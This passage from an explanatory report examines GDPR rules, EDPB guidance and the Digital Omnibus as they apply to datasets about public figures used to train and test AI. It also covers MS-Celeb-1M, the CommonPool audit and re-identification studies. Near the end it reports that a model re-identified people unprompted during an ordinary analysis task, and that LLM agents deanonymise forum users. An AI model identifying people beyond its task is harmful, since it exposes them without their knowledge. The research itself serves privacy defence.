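The company could instead try to rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it would have to check this for each person. A singer's diagnosis would qualify if she announced it on television, but not if a tabloid discovered it. Without these checks, the company has to delete the health column.

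Spouses and children are data subjects too. If each of the 1,000 people has a spouse and two children, the dataset covers up to 4,000 people, most of whom may have no public role. The GDPR requires controllers to take particular care when a data subject is a child. A test of factual recall also seems not to need children's names, since it could use awards and occupations instead. For the children, the company would probably fail both the necessity test and the balancing test.

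Whether to include spouses without their consent is harder to decide. Two film stars who married in front of photographers can expect the marriage to appear in a dataset, but an athlete's husband who has never given an interview has a much stronger argument for being left out. The company could include only spouses who are themselves in the sample of 1,000. Even this narrower column needs care, because a spouse's name can indicate sexual orientation.

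### Who is responsible when one group builds and another trains

Many entity datasets pass from the people who made them to developers they have never met. Each organisation's duties depend on what it decided in practice, whatever a contract calls it. The Board distinguishes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who is the controller |
|---|---|
| A developer hires a scraper and tells it what to collect | The developer. The scraper is a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf |
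| A group builds a dataset for its own purposes and a developer later trains on it | Each is the controller of its own processing |
| Both decide together what to collect and why | They are joint controllers |

The builder of a public research dataset and a developer who later uses it are probably usually separate controllers. The EDPB writes that the scraper is not, in principle, responsible for what someone else does with the data. The developer needs its own legal basis and must carry out its own balancing test. A company that downloads a university's test set and trains a model on it changes both the purpose of the processing and the likely consequences for the people in the dataset.

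The builder still has to justify releasing the file, since making data available to others is a form of processing. Restricting the licence to testing may help show that the builder thought about this, though it will not stop every misuse. The Board recommends that developers who reuse a dataset tell people how to contact whoever collected it, which is easy only if the builder has left contact details.

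The draft does not cover organisations that scrape data only to supply it to others, without training models themselves. This excludes many makers of entity datasets, although the GDPR still applies to them.

### Universities and the research rules

The draft also leaves out public bodies, even though many entity datasets come from universities. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their official tasks. A state university will therefore usually rely on the basis that allows processing necessary for a task in the public interest.

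This public-task basis must rest on EU or national law. That law need not mention language models or Wikidata, and one that gives a university the task of doing research may be enough. The university does not have to run the balancing test that a company would, but it must still show that it needs the data, and the law it relies on must be proportionate. The Dublin company's reasons for choosing 1,000 living people would justify the same choice by a university almost as well. Private universities may be able to rely on legitimate interest instead, depending on their status in national law.

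Article 89 of the GDPR requires further safeguards when personal data is used for scientific research. It does not provide a legal basis for using the data, although researchers sometimes treat it as permission. In particular, researchers must collect as little data as possible and use pseudonymised or anonymous data if the research can still succeed. A team that needs real names to question a model could therefore still remove them from the results it publishes.

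In return, the GDPR relaxes some of its other rules for research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer. National law may limit some individual rights if they would seriously impair the research, and it may allow the use of special category data.

Some national laws make it easier to use a dataset than to publish it. Under section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, researchers may process sensitive data without consent if their interest in doing so substantially outweighs that of the people concerned. They may publish personal data only with consent, or if publication is essential to an account of contemporary history. German state universities mostly follow the laws of their own federal state instead, so two German teams may have to follow different rules for the same file.

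It is also unclear how much corporate AI work counts as scientific research. The GDPR's preamble interprets the term broadly, to include privately funded research and technological development. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the Board adopted draft guidelines on the subject in 2026 and invited comments until 25 June. EU governments were discussing a legal definition at the same time. The proposal in the Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), draws on the Board's guidelines. A narrow definition would most affect companies that describe testing their own products as research.

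### Journalism and academic expression

Article 85 could free a dataset maker from more of the GDPR than the research rules do. It requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression. Where necessary for that purpose, they may exempt such work from the GDPR's main principles, the need for a legal basis and people's rights over their data. Sweden's exemption is especially broad, covering most of these duties.

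In *Satamedia*, the Court of Justice interpreted journalism broadly, holding that it can include any activity whose sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, even for profit and by text message. Even so, a public dataset of facts about celebrities may not qualify. The Court left the decision on the tax data to the Finnish courts, which found that publishing the entire collection was not journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had not violated the companies' freedom of expression by stopping this publication. It accepted that access to public records differs from the mass publication of raw data.

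This precedent makes it harder to call an entity dataset journalism. Academic expression may be a better description, at least for a paper that discusses named politicians. The argument is weaker for the underlying dataset, particularly if it contains thousands of facts that the paper never mentions, and weaker still for a company that trains a commercial model on it. Member states write these exemptions themselves, so a team cannot assume that an exemption in Sweden also applies in Germany.

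### Objections to the draft guidelines

Industry has criticised the Board's draft for asking too much. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, focuses on robots.txt in its August 2026 article *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. Website owners use this file to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, and the Board wants developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping in this way. Zyte's chief legal officer, Sally-Anne Hinfey, doubts that a file written for robots can represent a person's wishes, and warns that giving it legal force would create "accidental monopolies".

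The Board reasons that someone who posts on a platform that openly blocks scrapers cannot reasonably expect a developer to scrape the post for training. This makes sense for a platform's own users, but it is less convincing for an actor whose birthday appears on a film website, because she did not choose the site and probably knows nothing about its robots.txt file. The file shows what the website's owner wants, and Hinfey is right that this can differ from what the actor wants.

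*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law-firm blog Privacy World, credits the Board with admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected, that models cannot easily unlearn it, and that some of the questions belong partly to other authorities and courts. Its broader criticism is that the Board does not always adjust its requirements to match. The draft gives this criticism some support, because the Board concedes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can account for everything in a huge scraped dataset but still insists that the developer do so.

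The Board treats the difficulty as a reason to collect less data. This may frustrate a company that crawls much of the web, but it is reasonable for entity datasets. Their makers choose each property and can list every person, so they can hardly claim not to know what the datasets contain. They still face the problem of unlearning as soon as someone trains on the data.

The EDPB took comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026. As of early December it has not published a final version, so the details may still change. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, though national authorities would probably follow them.

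### The proposal to write AI into the GDPR

EU lawmakers may settle part of the question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would have added Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI. EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, notes that the proposal kept the balancing test and added stronger safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object that a company could not override.

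The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed course several times. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council's April 2026 draft rejected the clause outright, although the EU's data-protection authorities had supported the idea if lawmakers added safeguards. By 21 May the Council had put back some language on legitimate interest, MLex reported. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that there was still no separate article, and that much of the content had moved to recitals (the explanatory preamble to a law) and future guidance from the Board.

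In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent in September, companies argued that a recital would leave room for different interpretations across the EU and asked for the article to be restored.

The Council of the EU's negotiating position largely reflects this view. *Digital rulebook* (2026), published by the Council, announced the agreed position on 21 October. A new Article 88bis would let developers process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test remains, because it is part of legitimate interest, and that safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object apply whatever the legal basis. A separate exception covers sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating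 stance* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but add rules on pseudonymised data.

The privacy group noyb, by contrast, objects to the clause, which its founder Max Schrems calls "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the clause would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding, and that the safeguards the Council mentions merely repeat existing duties.

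noyb has a point about the safeguards. The right to object in the Council's version also appears weaker than the Commission's, since under the existing rule a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. But the claim that AI companies would automatically win is hard to square with a clause that relies on the ordinary legal basis, balancing test included. On Cornelißen's reading, the Dublin company would no longer have to argue that developing AI is a legitimate interest. It would still have to show why it needs 1,000 living people, and the exception for incidental data would not save its health column.

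None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Before Parliament can start negotiating a final text with the Council, it has to decide whether it wants an AI clause at all, whether to restore the stronger right to object, and how to treat sensitive data.

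## The view that being public is not permission to train on someone

Under legitimate interest, a dataset maker weighs its own reasons against an actor's interests and can use her data without asking her. Campaign groups such as noyb and EPIC, and many privacy scholars, think this leaves too much of the decision to the dataset maker. When a newspaper prints the actor's birthday or a fan uploads a photograph of her, the public may look at it, but on this view she has not agreed to let a company train an AI system on it.

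### Information carries the norms of its setting

The main theory behind this view is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Hospitals, schools and friendships all have norms about who may tell what to whom, and she argues that sharing information in breach of those norms can wrong someone even if it was never secret. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her pregnancy, but not a company that sells prams. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the idea that information is either secret and protected or public and free for any use.

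The theory describes any movement of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality, payment or consent. A case from *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the audit of the scraped image dataset CommonPool, shows how these can change. A school student gave an interview for a news article about a queer event and supplied a photograph, which later ended up in the dataset with a caption naming the student. (The audit altered details in its examples so that nobody could trace the people in them.)

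| Feature | In the article | In CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The student | The student |
| Sender | The student, through a news site | The dataset's makers |
| Recipient | The site's readers | Anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Kind of information | Name, photograph and attendance at a queer event | The same |
| Terms | The student agreed to appear in the article | The student agreed to nothing |

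Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a strong reason against a new use of information, but the use may still be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. Consent is only one of the terms on which information can be shared, so her theory does not require it in every setting.

An actor has a weaker complaint about her birthday than the student has about the photograph, because film journalists and fans have always repeated actors' ages to strangers. To object on Nissenbaum's grounds, the actor would have to show that AI training breaks an existing norm, which is difficult because the practice is so new that people still disagree about the norm.

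EU law contains a similar idea, since the balancing test takes account of people's reasonable expectations. But under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in final form on 10 November, expectations are only one factor among several, so a controller can pass the test even if its use of the data surprises people.

The lawyer Woodrow Hartzog calls the belief that public data is harmless the "public information fallacy". He and other legal scholars argue, as the US Supreme Court did in its 1989 ruling on criminal records, that the effort needed to gather scattered facts partly protects them until someone puts them in one place. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, give an example from ChatGPT's deep research tool, which found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often use a pet's name as a security question, so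 a trivial fact can help a thief get into an account. However, the tool found the name by searching the web, so a rule against training on personal data would not have stopped it.

### What noyb and EPIC are asking for

The Council's October 2026 position would let developers rely on legitimate interest when they build or run AI. noyb objects that this would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they wrote in chats or on social media decades ago. Max Schrems argues that people heard for decades that their data were safe and would at most be used for advertising. noyb also criticises the fast-track procedure, which included no assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. It expects the change to help large American companies most, because few European firms have comparable stores of data or the money to compete.

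In September, Schrems said of a leaked draft that AI companies' profits "would trump" the right to privacy. After the Council's vote, he softened this to "would typically trump", which better fits a text that keeps the balancing test.

The objection is strongest for private messages and old posts, which people wrote for friends or for a particular website. It is weaker for a list of awards from Wikidata. But the point about people who were never customers still applies to entity datasets. An athlete who has never used a chatbot has no contract with the company that trains on his entry, and was never shown terms of service that he could refuse.

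EPIC sent its comments on the EDPB's draft web-scraping guidelines on 30 October 2026. It asked the Board to say more firmly when developers cannot legally train AI on scraped data, "which is nearly always". It also asked the Board to cover data brokers, which scrape data and sell it for many purposes but fall outside the draft if they do not train AI themselves. EPIC warned that these brokers would otherwise not follow the draft's advice to define what they need, establish a legal basis and assess the risks before scraping.

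A wider scope would probably also cover many makers of entity datasets. The claim that such training is nearly always illegal is harder to defend than the request about brokers, because the draft gives examples of developers who could pass the balancing test, and the EDPB's November guidelines say that legitimate interest is not a "last resort".

Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues that AI models are too general in purpose to fit the legitimate interest test easily, since a controller can hardly weigh the consequences of uses it does not yet know. This problem is much smaller for a dataset with a single stated purpose, such as measuring how often a model gets birth dates wrong. The submission also calls scraping "invisible processing", because the people concerned are usually unaware of it.

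### How MS-Celeb-1M defined a celebrity

Critics of public datasets most often cite *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), in which five Microsoft researchers set a challenge to recognise one million celebrities from their faces and link each face to the right entry in a knowledge base. The researchers suggested uses such as captioning photographs and analysing news video.

The names came from Freebase, a public knowledge base that Google owned and shut down that year. Some of its contents moved to Wikidata. Like Wikidata, Freebase gave each person a permanent code. The researchers ranked its entries for people by how often they appeared on the web and kept the top million. For roughly the first 100,000, they then downloaded about 100 pictures each from image search engines. Guo and colleagues believed the resulting dataset, with some ten million images, was the largest public one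 of its kind.

In the dataset, "celebrity" meant someone whose name appeared often online. That included many actors and athletes, but also reporters with hundreds of bylined articles. Adam Harvey, a Berlin researcher who investigated the dataset for his project Megapixels, said that most of the people in it were American and British actors. He added in ITPro's *Microsoft's AI-powering database of celebrity faces has been taken down* that many others, including artists, activists, policy makers and academics, "must maintain an online presence for their professional lives".

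*Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, names several of them, including the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen; Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*; and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission who had worked on consumer privacy. Harvey noted that many people on the list had publicly criticised the technology that Microsoft was using their names and faces to build.

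Microsoft had not asked any of these people for consent, and those the Financial Times contacted did not know they were included. One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, said he was "in no sense a public person" and had not given up his right to privacy. According to Fortune (2019), the images came from sites such as Flickr, where many photographs carry Creative Commons licences. The photographer grants such a licence, so it could not replace the consent of the person in the picture.

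Harvey traced the dataset's users through citations in AI papers. They included IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi and military researchers. Two Chinese companies, SenseTime and Megvii, also used it. Both supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the authorities were tracking and detaining Uighurs and other Muslims. A citation shows that a company's researchers worked with the images, but not which products resulted. The reporting also doesn't describe anyone using the dataset to follow Zetter or Greenfield. They object that their faces helped build a surveillance technology that they had not agreed to support and that some of them opposed. Under contextual integrity, this can be a wrong even if no injury follows, but someone who asks only what new facts the dataset revealed would miss it.

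### The copies that survived

Microsoft took the dataset down in 2019, soon after the Financial Times reported on companies' use of it. Microsoft said that the site was for academic purposes, that the employee who ran it had left, and that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". It said it knew of no GDPR implications. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that Microsoft's lawyers were worried. The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify a person as special category data, and Veale doubted that the people in the dataset had clearly made their faces public themselves.

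"You can't make a data set disappear," Harvey told the Financial Times. He said people were still sharing the withdrawn images through GitHub, Dropbox and Baidu's cloud service, without Microsoft's licence or any of its controls.

Later research supports him. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M or one of two other datasets of faces and people, and found that researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, through copies and derivative datasets made from it. One derivative, MS1MV2, is a cleaned version with about 5.8 million images of some 85,000 people, and many researchers have trained face recognition models on it. Readers of a paper that mentions only MS1MV2 would not learn from it that Microsoft withdrew the original.

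This history is a strong argument against publishing first and dealing with objections later. Even if Greenfield had persuaded Microsoft to delete his pictures in 2019, they would have remained in every earlier download and its derivatives. Asking him in 2016 would have avoided this.

### What the CommonPool audit found

MS-Celeb-1M started from a list of names, whereas CommonPool's makers took 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from web pages without selecting particular people. A 2025 audit of CommonPool searched the data for both famous and unknown people.

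The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read text in the images and to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software made many mistakes. To find celebrities, they searched for names from Pantheon, a list of people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. They left out names that are also designer brands or ordinary phrases, such as "50 Cent".

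About 113,000 pairs mentioned a name on the list. The most common occupations were actor, athlete, musician and politician, and most of the people were American or British. Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. A matching name does not prove that a caption is about the celebrity, since many people share a name with someone famous. Even if every match is correct, celebrities appear in less than 1% of the sample.

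The same sample contained far more worrying material about people who were not famous:

- **Identity documents:** The auditors found passports, driving licences, birth certificates, and credit cards with their security codes.
- **Résumés:** They confirmed 168 as belonging to real people by matching at least three details to an online profile or news report. From this they estimated that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. Some listed disabilities, home addresses or the birth dates of children.
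- **Sensitive captions:** They found 22 that gave someone's name and sexual orientation, 42 that gave a name and religion, and 81 that gave a name and race or ethnicity. Some of these people were celebrities.
- **Children:** One picture showed a child unconscious in hospital, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default, but the auditors estimated that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. They found that 21% of the image links no longer worked, and about a fifth of those failures came from sites that refused access. Because CommonPool distributes links instead of pictures, someone who takes a photograph down keeps it out of later downloads from that address. But the caption and any copies of the photograph on other sites stay in the dataset. The auditors traced one image showing a US social security number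 to a social media account in the person's name, but CommonPool had collected it from a different website.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues that, under the GDPR, a developer who trains on CommonPool has no consent and may well fail the balancing test, because people did not expect this use and some posted their pictures before such AI systems existed. It also argues that the exemption for publicly available information in California and Oregon cannot cover the dataset as a whole, because an automated scraper does not check whether anyone lawfully made the information public.

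The argument about checking is convincing for 12.8 billion unsorted pairs but weaker for an entity dataset, whose maker can check the reference for each fact. Part of the audit's analysis of California law is also doubtful. It suggests that information may lose the exemption if a company uses it for a purpose other than the one it was published for, but California had deleted its rule on compatible purposes in 2019.

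A table of actors' birthdays and awards will not contain anything like a résumé or a hospital photograph. But a dataset maker who uses the names in that table to search the web for pictures, as Microsoft did, risks collecting such material.

### Could powerful people veto unflattering facts?

A serious drawback of requiring consent for everything is that the rule might give the most protection to the people who most need scrutiny. A minister with a fraud conviction could refuse to let developers train on records of it while allowing them to use her official biography. Anyone who then asked a chatbot about her would get a flattering answer. Companies and wealthy people could hire lawyers to monitor datasets, while a nurse with a common name would probably never know she was in one.

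One answer is to treat faces and facts differently. Developers would need permission in advance (opt-in) to use someone's face to train a recognition system, but could use published facts unless the person objected (opt-out). A minister who withholds her face from training isn't hiding her record, since voters can judge her criminal conviction without software that picks her out of a crowd. A face also deserves more caution than a list of awards because it is hard to change and lets others identify her wherever there is a camera. Opt-in for faces has some precedent in Illinois, which since 2008 has required private companies to get written consent before they collect scans of face geometry.

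For facts, the opt-out needs an exception for matters of public concern. Otherwise, the minister could again block training on facts about her. The GDPR's existing right to object allows such an exception, because a controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. The European Commission's original proposal on AI training made the right unconditional, which leaves no room for an exception. That would protect an athlete's husband better than the existing rule, but it would also let a politician remove a conviction from the training data.

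The auditors' model statute for US states, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, makes a related distinction. Government records and widely distributed media such as news broadcasts would generally count as public, while biometric data and children's data would not. But the statute is stricter than an opt-out. It would exclude most scraped data and would not presume that training is compatible with the original context unless the person had specifically consented. A conviction reported on television could remain public information that a developer has no clear right to train on. The statute therefore comes close to the veto that the distinction between faces and facts is meant to avoid, and a court might find that it conflicts with the First Amendment.

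Some who hold this view would not accept opt-outs at all. Privacy International criticises relying on them, and the CommonPool auditors point out that people cannot object to a dataset they have never heard of.

### Is it practical to ask everyone?

The other main reply is that developers cannot ask everyone. If it takes ten minutes to find a person's contact details, write to them and record the answer, asking the 100,000 people pictured in MS-Celeb-1M would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Asking everyone in CommonPool, which has billions of captions, is impossible because nobody knows who most of the people are.

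Privacy International answers that if a technology's design cannot uphold people's rights, innovation alone is no reason to permit it. On this reasoning, a developer unwilling to do the ten years of work needed to collect 100,000 faces should collect fewer. The CommonPool auditors add that some projects already work with volunteers, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, for which people record their own speech. They also recommend Common Corpus, a collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Such a collection helps with copyright, but a biography in it can still describe someone who has not agreed to the use of their data.

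Volunteers could replace celebrities in many face datasets, since a system can learn to compare faces without famous ones, but not in tests of what a model has learned about public figures. Such tests are often small. Writing to the 995 people in Wang and Song's audit, at ten minutes each, would take about four working weeks. Many would not reply, so a strict consent rule would still spoil the sample, but that would be enough time to tell them about the dataset and remove anyone who objected.

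## Whether removing the name makes an entry anonymous

Deleting the name from a knowledge base entry rarely makes the entry anonymous, because the facts that make people notable also tend to single them out. If the remaining data are anonymous, the dataset maker needs neither consent nor a legitimate interest.

### How few facts it takes

Information theory measures identifying information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides a group in half, so singling out one person among N people takes about log₂(N) bits. For a knowledge base of 12 million people, roughly the number in Wikidata, that is about 23.5 bits, or 24 well-chosen questions. A fact true of a share p of the people supplies −log₂(p) bits, so rare facts supply more than common ones.

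Suppose a dataset gives a person's date of birth, region of birth and occupation, but not their name. Assume that birth dates are spread over 100 years and that the knowledge base uses 100 regions and 50 occupations.

| Fact added | Possible values | Bits supplied | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 12,000,000 |
| Date of birth | 36,525 | 15.2 | 329 |
| Region of birth | 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
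| Occupation | 50 | 5.6 | 0.07 |

The three facts supply 27.4 bits, about four more than necessary. The expected number of other people who share all three is 0.07, so the probability that no one else does is about e^(−0.07), or 94%. If the dataset gives the town of birth instead of the region, nearly everyone is unique.

This calculation assumes that every value is equally common and that the facts are independent, meaning that one does not help to predict another. Real entries meet neither assumption. Recent birth dates are more common than old ones, many notable people come from big cities, and some occupations, such as footballer, account for a large part of Wikidata. Suppose a London footballer's birth date is three times as common as average, 2% of people in the knowledge base come from London, and 10% are footballers. About two other people then match him on all three facts. If Londoners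 of his generation are twice as likely as other people to be footballers, the number rises to four.

Gaps in the data also make matching harder, since many entries have only a year of birth or no birthplace at all.

A rare fact can come close to identifying a person even after the name is removed. By the end of 2025, ten people had been chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany. In a knowledge base of 12 million people, learning that an entry describes one of these chancellors narrows the candidates to ten, which supplies about 20 of the 23.5 bits needed to identify one person.

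### Why k-anonymity fails for biographies

In 1998, the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity, a well-known standard for anonymous tables. It concerns quasi-identifiers, which are facts that may identify someone in combination but not alone, such as gender, occupation and date of birth. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k people's rows. In a 5-anonymous table, someone who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers cannot narrow the search to fewer than five rows. To meet the standard, the person preparing the table deletes exact values or replaces them with broader ones, such as the decade of birth instead of the date.

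In a table that records nationality, decade of birth and highest office, "German, 1950s, chancellor" fits Angela Merkel, Olaf Scholz and Friedrich Merz, so their rows are 3-anonymous. Adding a column for gender makes Merkel's row unique. To hide her again, the table's maker would have to delete that column or replace "chancellor" with "politician". The replacement would remove the most important fact about Merkel for a researcher testing what a model knows about her.

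Every extra column makes it harder to anonymize an entry by removing the name. Twenty-four independent yes-or-no columns would be enough to distinguish 12 million people. Staufer's dataset has about ten times as many columns, often with thousands of possible values each.

k-anonymity also works best when outsiders know only some of the columns. In a hospital table, a neighbour may know a patient's age and postcode but not the diagnosis, so the hospital can blur the age and postcode and keep the diagnosis exact. In an entity dataset drawn from Wikidata, anyone can look up every column, so the maker would have to blur them all.

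Broad labels make people harder to identify, but a combination of them can still single someone out. The four labels that Wang and Song gave each of their 995 celebrities allow 1,920 combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about 60% of the celebrities would have one to themselves. In practice many would share one, because more than a third of them work in film and television. An elderly politician from a country with few people in the dataset could easily still be unique.

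### The early evidence on uniqueness

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that date of birth, gender and five-digit postcode single out 87% of Americans. The formula above gives nearly the same result. In a postcode area of 8,500 people, about the average at the time, there are 4,250 women and some 29,000 possible birth dates, so about 86% of the women share their birth date with no other woman in the area. Real postcode areas vary a lot in size, and Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at about 63%.

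*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a statistical model that estimates, from a sample, how likely a match is to be correct. The model implied that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete. This contradicts the common defence that a match might be the wrong person because a published dataset usually covers only a sample of the population. A dataset maker who takes 1,000 people from Wikidata therefore cannot rely on the millions left out to make a match uncertain.

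In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could name people from text. They masked the subject's name in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave models the first 1,000 characters of each. They also tested models on 7,673 Swiss court rulings from 2019 that the court had already anonymised.

In tests by Nyffenegger and colleagues, the best models did well at naming people from Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, though the scoring was generous. A model had five guesses, and matching part of the name was enough, so "Max Orwell" counted as correct for George Orwell. On court rulings, only two small models trained on legal text succeeded, and they named just one person. GPT-4 identified defendants in a set of seven rulings, but the researchers had already identified them by hand and gave the model the relevant news articles. They concluded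 that the risk to people in court rulings was minimal for the time being. An entity dataset, however, is much more like the Wikipedia biographies than the rulings.

### What newer models can do

In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) used software to remove all the places, dates and organisations it could detect, as well as names, from 298 Wikipedia biographies. They then used a small model to try to restore what had been removed. It restored 6% exactly without other documents, just under 10% with access to the rest of Wikipedia but not the original biography, and 80% when the original was included.

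An attacker trying to identify a public figure from an entry with the name removed can usually compare it with the original biography on Wikipedia, whereas an attacker would rarely have the original of a private document such as a medical note.

Other researchers have tried to rewrite celebrity biographies so that a model cannot guess the name. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) used biographies from DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia. The original texts had a risk score of 100. A commercial masking tool lowered the score only to 78, while the best method, in which one model repeatedly tries to guess the person and another removes the clues, lowered it to 53. A classifier could still identify the person's occupation from the best method's texts 96% of the time. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo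 and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same biographies as a benchmark and gave the guessing model three attempts at the name.

Since then, AI agents that search the web or run their own code have made identification cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

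Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a 2008 attack in which researchers identified people in anonymous Netflix ratings. An agent had to find one user among 1,000 from a few slightly altered ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60% for the original method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 reached 99%. In a separate benchmark, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though it was given an ordinary analysis task with no instruction to identify anyone.

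In the largest recent test, *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had taken public questions on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The interviews left out names and other direct identifiers. Of 15 model configurations, the best five identified 47 to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15 to 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training.

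Wen and Li then tested defences on a sample of interviews that models had identified. After they masked all named people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the models to respect privacy cut correct answers from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it.

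Lermen et al. and Wen and Li both selected people who had publicly revealed their identities, so their success rates are probably higher than they would be for people who have tried to stay anonymous. But more has usually been written about public figures than about the people in these tests.

The person described in an unnamed Wikidata row is even easier to identify, because the facts are already in separate columns. Anyone can enter the birth date, birthplace and occupation into Wikidata's free query service and get a list of matching people in seconds, without using AI.

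Identifying whom a row describes reveals little new if every fact in it came from Wikidata. But if the dataset's maker has added a guess at an actor's ethnicity or a rating of how aggressive her posts are, identifying her links that label to her name.

### Whose means of identification count

Under the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account cost, time and technology. These can include other people's means as well as the dataset maker's. In three cases, the Court of Justice of the EU has explained whose means count. The two most recent arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way.

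In *Breyer* (2016), German government websites had stored visitors' IP addresses, temporary numbers that only an internet provider could match to a customer. The Court held that the addresses could be personal data for the government too, since it had legal ways to get the provider's information, for instance after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if the law prohibited identifying the visitors, or if doing so took so much effort that the risk of identification was insignificant.

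*OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P, 2024) is the closest case to a dataset entry with the name removed. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a scientist it suspected of misusing a research grant. The press release did not name her but gave her nationality, the approximate size of the grant and the fact that her father worked at the university. Journalists worked out who she was, and the Court held that the press release contained her personal data.

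According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), an assessment of whether a press release is anonymous has to consider what journalists could find out, because the release is meant for them and investigative journalists have better research skills than most people. The EDPB considers investigative journalists especially relevant when the data concern people in the public eye. They can also download a public dataset, so its maker has to expect the same level of skill.

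*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025) is more favourable to recipients of coded data. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks for the EU, asked shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them, while remaining personal data for the SRB.

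The SRB still had to tell the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their comments. That duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the organisation itself can identify people at that point.

### Why a public key defeats the codes

Replacing names with Q-identifiers probably doesn't make a university's dataset anonymous under *EDPS v SRB* for everyone who downloads it. The SRB kept its key to itself, but Wikidata publishes the key to Q-identifiers, so anyone who types Q567 into its search box gets the page on Angela Merkel.

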